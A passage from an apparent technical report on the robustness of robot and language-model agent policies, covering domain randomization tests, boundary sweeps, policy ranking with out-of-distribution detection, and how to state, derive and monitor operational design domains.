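In the spring test, each added spring pulls its joint back towards the starting position with 250 N·m per radian, so it reaches 50 N·m after 0.2 radians, or about 11 degrees. Beyond that angle, the spring is stronger than any torque the random networks produced in training. This may be one reason the robot slowed to less than half the commanded speed, although it kept walking. Even without springs, the conventional policy's average speed fell to 0.17 m/s when joint damping and friction were at the top of their ranges.

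On the real TOCABI, policies from all three methods walked about equally well on the laboratory floor. The researchers then changed the robot's feet, added batteries, and had it walk over a gym mat 6 cm thick. All the policies trained with conventional randomization fell, while some of the ERFI policies and all the policies trained with random networks crossed the mat. The test covered only three policies per method and changed the feet, batteries and floor together, but it showed a difference between the methods that had not appeared on the laboratory floor.

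### An experiment with language-model agents

The same question arises for software agents, in which a language model completes tasks by calling tools such as a calendar or a database. *AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether training an agent on some kinds of disturbance helps it handle a kind it was not trained on.

A language model with three billion parameters was trained by reinforcement learning on about 4,000 tasks that contained typos, reworded instructions, duplicate tools and misleading tool descriptions, but no runtime errors. In the test, the agent's first tool call always failed, for example with a timeout, and the agent had to retry. The table compares this model with one trained on undisturbed tasks and with the original model before either training. The last column is calculated from the reported gaps.

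| Model | Accuracy on undisturbed tasks | Accuracy after a runtime error |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 60.8% | 37.1% |
| Trained on undisturbed tasks | 63.8% | 32.3% |
| Trained on disturbed tasks | 64.3% | 41.2% |

The gap between the two columns is 23.7 percentage points for the original model. Training on undisturbed tasks widened it by 7.8 points, to 31.5, while training on disturbed tasks left it nearly unchanged at 23.1. Nearly all of the 8.4-point difference between the two trained models therefore comes from avoiding the widening caused by undisturbed tasks. The model trained on disturbed tasks also beat the original by about 4 points in accuracy after a runtime error.

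Zhou and colleagues attribute the improvement to greater persistence. The model trained on undisturbed tasks gave up without a second tool call 380 times, compared with about 240 times for the other model. Wrong second calls rose from 428 to about 462, so the more persistent model did not always retry correctly. Persistence is useful after a timeout, but it would be less useful, and possibly harmful, if the missing effect were a charge to the user for every attempt.

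A second experiment gives a better estimate of how much training on other disturbances helps. The agents had to choose between tools with misleading names or descriptions, and the model trained on undisturbed tasks got 18.8% right. Training on other kinds of disturbance raised this to 23.0%, and a training set of the same size that also included misleading descriptions raised it to 30.3%. Training on other disturbances thus achieved a little over a third of the improvement that direct training did.

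### Finding where success falls

To find out how far a robot policy's abilities extend, the designer can test it at values that get steadily further from its training ranges. *ROBOGATE* (2026) takes this approach to robot manipulation. It varies the same kinds of parameters that designers randomize in training, such as friction, mass and appearance, and maps where the policy goes from succeeding to failing. A search for the worst case, such as those in the previous section, would return individual failures and not the shape of the boundary. A boundary sweep can follow these steps:

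1. Choose a success level before testing, such as 90%, and define what counts as success.
2. Vary one parameter at a time, with the others at their nominal values. Continue past both ends of its range until success falls below the chosen level or the values become physically impossible.
3. Vary parameters in pairs, starting with those that affect the same physical limit.
4. Add one effect that was absent from training, such as springy joints or a soft floor, and increase it gradually. Repeat with other effects if possible.
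5. Report the values at which success falls below the chosen level, along with the number of trials and the settings of all the other parameters.

The third step can change the result considerably. Suppose the delivery robot trained only on level floors and always drives at 2.8 m/s, the highest speed from which it can stop within 1 m at a friction of 0.4. On a downward slope of angle $\theta$, gravity works against the brakes, and the robot stops in time only if

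$$\mu\cos\theta - \sin\theta \ge 0.4.$$

The nominal friction is 0.8. Varying one parameter at a time, the designer finds that the robot copes with friction down to 0.4 on level floors and with slopes of up to 20 degrees at nominal friction. Someone reading those two limits might send the robot down a 10-degree ramp with a friction of 0.5, a combination that neither test covered. The table gives the limits found by varying both parameters together.

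| Friction | Steepest slope on which the robot stops in time |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 20° |
| 0.6 | 11° |
| 0.5 | 6° |
| 0.4 | 0° |

With ten parameters, 15 values of each and 200 episodes per setting, sweeping each parameter alone takes 30,000 episodes, while testing a full grid for all 45 pairs takes about 2 million. A designer can avoid most of the pair tests by starting with a coarse grid and adding tests only where the success rate changes. *ROBOGATE* similarly concentrates its samples near the boundary between success and failure.

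The fourth step gives the least complete answer, since no list of added effects can include everything the designer forgot. The step can still expose a weakness, as adding joint springs did for TOCABI's conventional policy. Real failures and differences between simulators are good sources of effects to add.

The designer should also check a few points near the boundary on the real robot, for example by loading it with weights or putting it on a mat. A handful of trials can show that a boundary is badly wrong, but that is too few to confirm that it is right. If the robot succeeds in all ten of ten trials, its true success rate could still be as low as 74% at the usual 95% confidence level.

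### Ranking policies with real images

Real tests are slow. The grasping policies that Leibovich and colleagues studied took 60 to 75 minutes each to test on a robot, and a team that tries many randomization schemes may have hundreds of policies. Their method, called Validate on Sim, Detect on Real, ranks the policies before any of them runs on the robot. It combines a test in simulation with out-of-distribution detection, which estimates how unusual new data looks compared with the training data:

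1. Test every policy in the same set of simulated scenes, which were absent from training, and record its score.
2. Run each policy in its own training scenes and record the activations (the numerical outputs) of one layer of its network. Fit a Gaussian mixture to them, which describes them as a set of overlapping bell-shaped clusters.
3. Feed a fixed set of real observations, consisting of camera images and arm positions, to each policy. Calculate how probable the resulting activations are under that policy's mixture.
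4. Rescale both scores so that the worst policy gets 0 and the best gets 1, then multiply them.

If domain randomization has worked, the network should respond to the real scene as it would to another training scene, and the score from the third step should be high. Multiplying the two scores favors policies that do well on both tests. A policy that scores 0.9 in simulation and 0.2 on real observations gets 0.18, while one that scores 0.6 and 0.7 gets 0.42.

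Leibovich and colleagues trained 60 policies to lift a small cube, using 20 randomization schemes. To find the true ranking, they tested each policy with 49 grasps on a real arm and then repeated all the tests, which took about 130 hours. Success rates ranged from 0 to 92%. The method needed only 100 real observations, taken from grasps by a simple scripted program. Using only the first observation from each of 64 grasps worked about as well.

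They measured accuracy by rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. They calculated 225 rankings, varying the network layers, mixtures, validation scenes and definition of success. The combined score beat the simulation score alone in 87% of them and the score on real observations alone in 86%. It always beat an established method that judges policies from recorded successes and failures, even though that method had data from 2,940 real grasps. The 225 rankings all involve the same 60 policies and one task, so they are much weaker evidence than 225 separate experiments.

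Compared with simulation alone, the real observations raised the rank correlation by an average of 53% when the validation scenes had no randomization, 8% with mild randomization and 5% with heavy randomization. A team without real images can therefore get most of the benefit by validating its policies in heavily randomized scenes.

The method misses unfamiliar changes in cues that a policy has learned to ignore. If a sorting policy ignores colour, an unfamiliar colour in a real image barely changes the policy's activations, so the method classifies the image as normal. The simulated test would reveal this problem only if the simulated task required colour.

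Leibovich and colleagues varied only the appearance of the scene and left friction and mass for future work. A photograph of a floor may reveal little about its friction, so detecting unfamiliar friction would probably require recordings of the robot moving on the floor. The method also ranks policies without predicting their success rates. The 60 policies averaged about 30% success on the real arm, so a team could rank a poor set perfectly and still have no policy worth using.

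## Stating the ranges as an operational design domain

A team that knows where its policy works still has to tell other people where they may use the robot. A limit such as "friction above 0.4" doesn't help a warehouse manager decide whether the robot can be used on a wet floor. Engineers of self-driving cars state the limits of their systems as an operational design domain (ODD), the conditions under which a system is designed to operate.

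### How road and aviation engineers write one

The term "operational design domain" (ODD) comes from SAE J3016, the SAE International standard that defines the levels of driving automation. It describes an ODD as the operating conditions in which a driving system is "specifically designed to function". These can include limits on environment, geography and time of day, and traffic or road features that must be present or absent.

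Shakeri (2024), in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, objects that the standard leaves terms such as "operating condition" undefined. Shakeri defines the operational domain as everything that vehicles can encounter. The ODD is the part of it in which a particular system is designed to work safely, and the ODD specification is the finite list of statements that defines this part. ISO 34503, an international standard from 2023, supplies vocabulary for such statements in a taxonomy of attributes. Shakeri argues that this taxonomy describes the operational domain, although people call it an ODD taxonomy. Giving a car a better camera changes its ODD but not the list of possible kinds of weather.

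In Shakeri's example, a system may operate only on motorways, where pedestrians are prohibited, at up to 60 km/h. The formal version has three statements:

$$A_1 = \text{motorway}, \qquad A_2 = \text{false}, \qquad A_3 < 60\ \text{km/h}.$$

$A_1$ is the road type, $A_2$ is true whenever a pedestrian is on the road, and $A_3$ is the speed. Even in this example, translating the sentence into a formula changes its meaning. The sentence allows exactly 60 km/h, which the formula excludes. More seriously, pedestrians are prohibited on a motorway at all times, but $A_2$ becomes true when a stranded driver steps out of a car. The system has then left its ODD under the formula, although under the original sentence it is still inside and has to cope with the driver on the road.

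Aviation's long-standing equivalent is the flight envelope, the combinations of altitude and speed at which an aircraft must work. Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues extend this practice to machine learning in *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (2023). They sort the parameters into three groups: environmental ones such as temperature and wind, operational ones such as altitude and pitch, and system health, which covers wear and failed sensors. They then define a separate ODD for each layer of the aircraft.

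In one takeoff example, a component has to work from Mach 0 to 0.4 and from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above it. There is too little takeoff data from below sea level to train on, so the learned model inside the component gets a smaller operational design domain (ODD) that starts at 0 feet. The component must recognize lower airfields and use something other than the model there. A robot can be built the same way, with a learned policy for dry floors and a slow conventional controller for other floors.

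Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026) write in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* that ODDs have become a key instrument in several regulatory frameworks. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency applies the concept to any AI-based system.

### How an ODD differs from a set of ranges

A randomization scheme and an ODD can both contain the line "slope, 0 to 15%", but people use them for different purposes.

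| | Randomization range | ODD |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Generates training worlds | Tells people where the system may run |
| Quantities | Simulator settings, such as a friction coefficient | Conditions someone can observe, such as a wet floor |
| Outside the limits | Training never goes there | The system must stop, slow down or hand over |
| Supporting evidence | The policy has practised there | The policy has passed tests there |
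| Variable not listed | Keeps one fixed value | May take any value |

The last row is easy to overlook. If a simulator has no parameter for rain, the robot has trained only in dry conditions. But an ODD specification that doesn't mention rain permits it, so a designer who copies a list of ranges into an ODD places no limits on conditions the simulator left out.

Training a policy on a range of disturbances does not guarantee that it can handle the whole range, as the sprinting humanoid shows. Huang and colleagues trained it with random pushes that changed its velocity by up to 1 m/s. They tested pushes of this maximum size in simulation, with 50 trials for each direction and speed. The robot recovered from every push when running at 1.0 or 5.5 m/s. At 6.5 m/s, it recovered from only 56% of backward pushes and 72% of sideways ones.

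Training covered speeds up to 5.5 m/s, so the test at 6.5 m/s combined a push within the training range with a speed above it. Without pushes, the policy followed a command of 6.5 m/s to within about 0.1 m/s. Tests can therefore justify a speed limit above the training range, but not in combination with the full range of pushes. Either the ODD allows 6.5 m/s only where nobody can bump into the robot, or it limits the speed to 5.5 m/s. Even at 5.5 m/s, 50 recoveries in 50 trials are compatible with a true success rate of 94%.

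### Reading one paper's ranges as operating limits

The appendix of the sprinting paper lists the randomization ranges and describes the simulated terrain and motor delay. Huang and colleagues present these as training settings, not as operating limits. The last three columns below are this report's illustrative translation.

| Training setting | What a reader might assume | Observable condition | Test that would support it |
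|---|---|---|---|
| Base mass ±5 kg | The robot can carry 5 kg | A pack of up to 5 kg strapped to the torso | Runs on the real robot with 0, 2.5 and 5 kg |
| Centre of mass ±5 cm | The load can be off-centre | The pack's centre is within 20 cm of the torso's centre | Runs with the pack at the front, back and sides |
| Pushes of up to 1 m/s horizontally, every 5 to 10 s | The robot withstands bumps | People nearby walk but don't run | A padded weight swung at the robot at several running speeds |
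| Slopes of 5 to 15% | It can run on hills | Paths no steeper than 15%, about 8.5 degrees | Runs up and down measured slopes |
| Rough ground, height noise of 0.5 to 3.5 cm | It can run on uneven ground | Firm ground with bumps no higher than 3.5 cm | Runs over boards of known height |
| Motor delay of 0 to 20 ms | It tolerates slow motors | The logged delay stays below 20 ms | Runs with extra delay added in small steps |

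Several of these translations need assumptions that the ranges don't supply. Suppose the torso weighs 30 kg. A 5 kg pack centred 20 cm behind the torso's centre of mass moves the combined centre of mass by 5 × 20 / 35, or 2.9 cm, which is inside the range. At 40 cm, the shift would be 5.7 cm, which is outside. The two rows are also linked in reality, because a pack both adds mass and shifts the centre of mass. Independent draws can shift the centre of mass without adding any mass.

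If a 70 kg person walking at 1.4 m/s bumps into the stationary robot, which also weighs 70 kg, and the two move on together, the robot's velocity changes by 0.7 m/s. The same person running at 3 m/s would change it by 1.5 m/s, more than any push in training.

Huang and colleagues simulated a 70 kg robot, but the robot that achieved the paper's headline result, an average of 7.14 m/s over 100 metres, weighed 60 kg. They don't explain whether they retrained the policy for the lighter robot. If they didn't, the robot was 10 kg lighter than its model, while the range in the mass row allows a difference of 5 kg in the base. The run would then be good evidence that the policy works outside the range, at least on an athletics track. An ODD would have to state which of the two robots it covers.

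Friction is harder to translate than any of these. The *HoloMotion-1 Technical Report* (2026), on another humanoid controller, lists static friction coefficients from 0.3 to 1.6, and *DexWeave* (2026), on a humanoid that walks while handling objects, lists 0.4 to 1.8. A friction coefficient describes a pair of surfaces, so we can't tell which floors either range covers without knowing the material of the foot's sole. Physics engines also combine one coefficient for the foot with another for the ground. If the foot's coefficient is 0.3 and the ground's is 1.0, multiplying them gives a slippery contact of 0.3, while averaging them gives a fairly grippy 0.65.

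A team can measure the real static friction coefficient by loading a spare foot with weights and pulling it across the floor with a force gauge. If the foot and weights total 10 kg and start to slide at 40 N, the coefficient is 40/98, or about 0.41. The team can write "dry tile, clean soles" in the ODD and keep the measurement as evidence.

The sprinting paper's settings don't cover rain, wind, temperature, soft ground, stairs or obstacles. Huang and colleagues say that stairs and unstructured ground would require sensors that perceive the surroundings, which the policy doesn't use. Wind could matter more than it seems, because at the highest speed they tested on hardware, the hip and knee joints worked at about 99% of their torque limits, which would leave almost no torque to resist a headwind. A sensible ODD would explicitly exclude each of these conditions until someone has tested it.

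### Limits with a margin

The ODD should be smaller than the region where the policy passed its tests, because staff will measure conditions imperfectly and the robot will wear. On a downward slope of angle $\theta$, the delivery robot that always drives at 2.8 m/s stops in time if $\mu\cos\theta - \sin\theta \ge 0.4$. Suppose the staff's friction tester can be wrong by 0.05, and worn wheels and dust can lower $\mu$ by another 0.05. The designer then subtracts 0.1 from each measured $\mu$ before calculating the steepest ramp allowed, and rounds the angle down.

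| What staff see | Measured friction | Friction assumed | Steepest ramp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry rubber flooring | At least 0.8 | 0.7 | 15° |
| Dry tile | At least 0.6 | 0.5 | 5° |
| Wet floor, or any floor not measured | Unknown | None | Keep off |

The safe limit on slope depends on friction, so a single limit for each would either allow the 15-degree tile ramp or ban the 15-degree rubber one. The table therefore splits the ODD into small boxes that all fit inside the curved safe region. Christensen and colleagues mention earlier work that splits complex domains in the same way and calls the pieces micro ODDs. The boxes exclude some usable floors, such as level tile with a friction of 0.55, but they give staff rules they can follow.

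Software can use the curved boundary directly. Scenic, a programming language that Fremont and co-authors published in 2019 for describing test scenes, has separate commands for a range and for a constraint that links several ranges:

```
friction = Range(0.5, 0.8)
slope = Range(0, 15) deg
require (friction - 0.1) * cos(slope) - sin(slope) >= 0.4
```

Scenic draws both values and redraws them if they violate the constraint in the last line. This also excludes impossible combinations if someone has written a rule against them. The constraint changes the distribution as well as the support. It rejects slippery floors more often than grippy ones, so the accepted scenes have a higher average friction than the distribution in the first line.

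For road vehicles, the standards organization ASAM has been developing OpenODD, a machine-readable format for describing operational design domains. A shared file would let a team use the same limits for simulation, testing and the robot's own checks, and would make any change to those limits obvious.

### Deriving the domain from data

A designer can work out the ODD's boundary by hand for two parameters, but perhaps no one knows its shape when there are ten. Christensen and colleagues therefore construct the ODD from recorded operating conditions.

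The obvious construction is a convex hull, the smallest region without dents or holes that contains all the recorded points. But it can include conditions nobody has tried. Suppose a 10 kg robot has climbed a 30-degree ramp empty and a 5-degree ramp with a 50 kg load. Each climb takes a force of about 50 N. The hull includes the point halfway between them, a 25 kg load on a 17.5-degree ramp, which takes about 103 N. A robot whose motors can deliver only 60 N will roll backward on that ramp.

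Christensen and colleagues instead surround each recorded point $x_i$ with a bell-shaped function $\alpha_i(x)$, which is 1 at the point and falls towards 0 with distance. They combine these functions into one score, the affinity:

$$\alpha(x) = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{N}\left(1 - \alpha_i(x)\right).$$

If only two recorded points are nearby and contribute 0.6 and 0.5, the affinity is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. A new condition counts as inside the ODD if its affinity reaches a threshold $\zeta$. The designer chooses how often the ODD may wrongly exclude a valid condition, say 10% of the time, and the method uses recordings it held back earlier to set $\zeta$ for that rate. If there are also recordings of conditions known to be outside the ODD, the method shrinks the nearby bells until those conditions have affinities below a second, lower limit.

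They tested this on two parts of an aircraft collision avoidance system whose true ODD was known, using 622,110 recorded states for vertical manoeuvres and 385,925 for horizontal ones. More than 99% of the test points that the method accepted were inside the true ODD. But with the threshold set for 10% wrong exclusions, it accepted only 59% of the valid test points for vertical manoeuvres and 46% for horizontal ones. The 10% applies to new data that resembles the recordings, and the recordings did not cover large parts of the true ODD.

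Another test removed a region from the vertical system's data and checked whether each method would still accept points from it. The convex hull accepted 54.7% of them and the affinity method 4.2%. Giving the affinity method examples from that region, labeled as outside the domain, lowered its rate to 0.55%.

Christensen and colleagues stress that the result shows where the data are dense, not where operation is safe. Any unsafe conditions in the recordings end up inside the ODD. If a robotics team entered the parameter values from training, it would get back its sampling distribution, including the simulated worlds where the robot fell over. The team would do better to enter the settings where the policy reached the required success rate in repeated tests, and mark the settings where it fell short as outside the ODD. The shape of the boundary would still depend on how densely the team tested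 near it.

### How often each condition occurs

An ODD that gives only limits does not distinguish a condition that occurs every day from one that occurs once a year. This matters when a team quotes a success rate. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) gives the example of a classifier that recognizes 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester whose images are 90% cats measures 94% accuracy, and a tester whose images are 90% dogs measures 86%. With cats and dogs in the proportions found in Germany, about four to three, the accuracy is 90.7%. Both testers measured correctly, but on unrepresentative samples.

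The same is true of a robot that passes 98% of episodes drawn from its training ranges. That rate was measured with friction spread evenly across its range, and friction is not distributed that way in any real building.

Wiesbrock's remedy is to attach probabilities to the ODD. The designer divides it into classes, such as "damp floor, ramp, heavy load". There are too many combinations to estimate individually, so the designer estimates the frequency of each condition separately and describes the dependencies between conditions as functions, for instance that skiers are rare in hot regions. An algorithm then calculates the probability of each combination.

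Dependencies between conditions can change a test plan a lot. Suppose 10% of a delivery robot's route is damp and 10% is on ramps. If the two are independent, damp ramps make up 1% of the route and should get about 10 of every 1,000 tests. If all the ramps are at entrances where people track in rain, the share could be as high as 10%, or 100 tests. A simulator that samples dampness and slope independently will produce damp ramps about 1% of the time in either case.

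The probabilities also help a team decide when to stop testing. In the simplest case, every test has the same unknown probability of failure. If $n$ representative tests all pass, the team can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below $p_0$ once $(1-p_0)^n \le 0.05$. This takes 299 tests for a failure rate of 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. The claim concerns the average over the ODD, so all the remaining failures could still occur on damp ramps. Wiesbrock recommends dividing classes further until the failure rate within each is roughly uniform, but concedes that this is hardly possible systematically. A team can at least test the rare, dangerous classes separately and report their results alongside the average.

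### Noticing when the robot leaves its ODD

An ODD is of little use unless something detects when the robot has left it. In a self-driving car, a monitor does this and can prompt the driver to take over or start a minimal risk manoeuvre, such as pulling over. A robot's monitor can check some conditions directly, but it has to estimate others or infer that something is unfamiliar.

| Method | Example for a delivery robot | Main weakness | Possible fallback |
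|---|---|---|---|
| Direct measurement | A tilt sensor reads 7° where the limit is 5° | A faulty or badly calibrated sensor | Stop and take another route |
| Estimated parameter | Gentle braking shows how slippery the floor is | The robot must already be on the floor | Slow down and turn back |
| Out-of-distribution detector | Camera images differ from those in the tests | It doesn't identify the cause | Stop and call a person |
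| Human check | Staff look for wet floors before each shift | People forget, and floors change | Keep the robot parked |

The fallback should allow for errors in the estimate. If the robot estimates a friction of 0.30 and could be wrong by 0.05, it should assume 0.25 and slow from 2.8 to 2.2 m/s, so that it can still stop within 1 m. A policy's memory may not provide an accurate enough estimate. OpenAI's probe could barely predict from the cube policy's memory whether the cube was heavier or lighter than average, although the policy handled the cube well.

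Every monitor raises some false alarms and misses some real exits from the ODD. If its threshold allows a false alarm in 10% of checks and it makes one independent check per second, the robot will stop for no reason every 10 seconds on average. Lowering the rate to 0.1% extends this to about 17 minutes, but the monitor will then miss more real exits. In practice, alarms would cluster because successive checks are usually similar. Christensen and colleagues' way of setting the threshold controls only the false alarms. To estimate how many exits the monitor misses, the team needs examples from outside the ODD. Christensen and colleagues also suggest using the affinity for graded warnings, so that a robot could slow down as the affinity falls and stop only below the threshold.

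A monitor also has to react early enough for the fallback to work. On a surface with a friction coefficient of 0.3, anything moving at 6.5 m/s needs at least 7.2 m to stop, and a monitor that takes half a second to react adds more than 3 m. The sprinting humanoid has no camera in its control loop, so it could detect a wet patch only by stepping on it, and it would fall if it switched off its motors. Someone therefore has to inspect the track before it runs.

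A monitor that compares inputs with the ODD's limits can miss two kinds of error. In Kaakai and colleagues' first example, a data-processing fault turns an altitude of 20,000 feet into 2,000. The wrong value is well within the takeoff domain, so a range check accepts it. They suggest comparing the value with an independent source, as a robot might compare its wheel speed with its camera's estimate of motion.

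The other error comes from omitting a parameter. The same airspeed corresponds to a lower Mach number in warm air than in cold. If the ODD lists altitude and Mach number but not temperature, a model on a hot day can receive an input that looks normal and give the wrong response. Kaakai and colleagues note that a monitor may be unable to detect such cases, because any quantity that revealed them would already be among the parameters. Sometimes the effects are detectable, for example when the model's output leaves its normal range and a backup can take over.

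A delivery robot's ODD might cover only friction, slope and payload, leaving out the softness of thick carpet. Staff might notice only that the robot turns slowly and keeps clipping the same doorway. Once the team finds the cause, it can add floor softness to the ODD, exclude carpet for now, and test how soft a floor the robot can handle.
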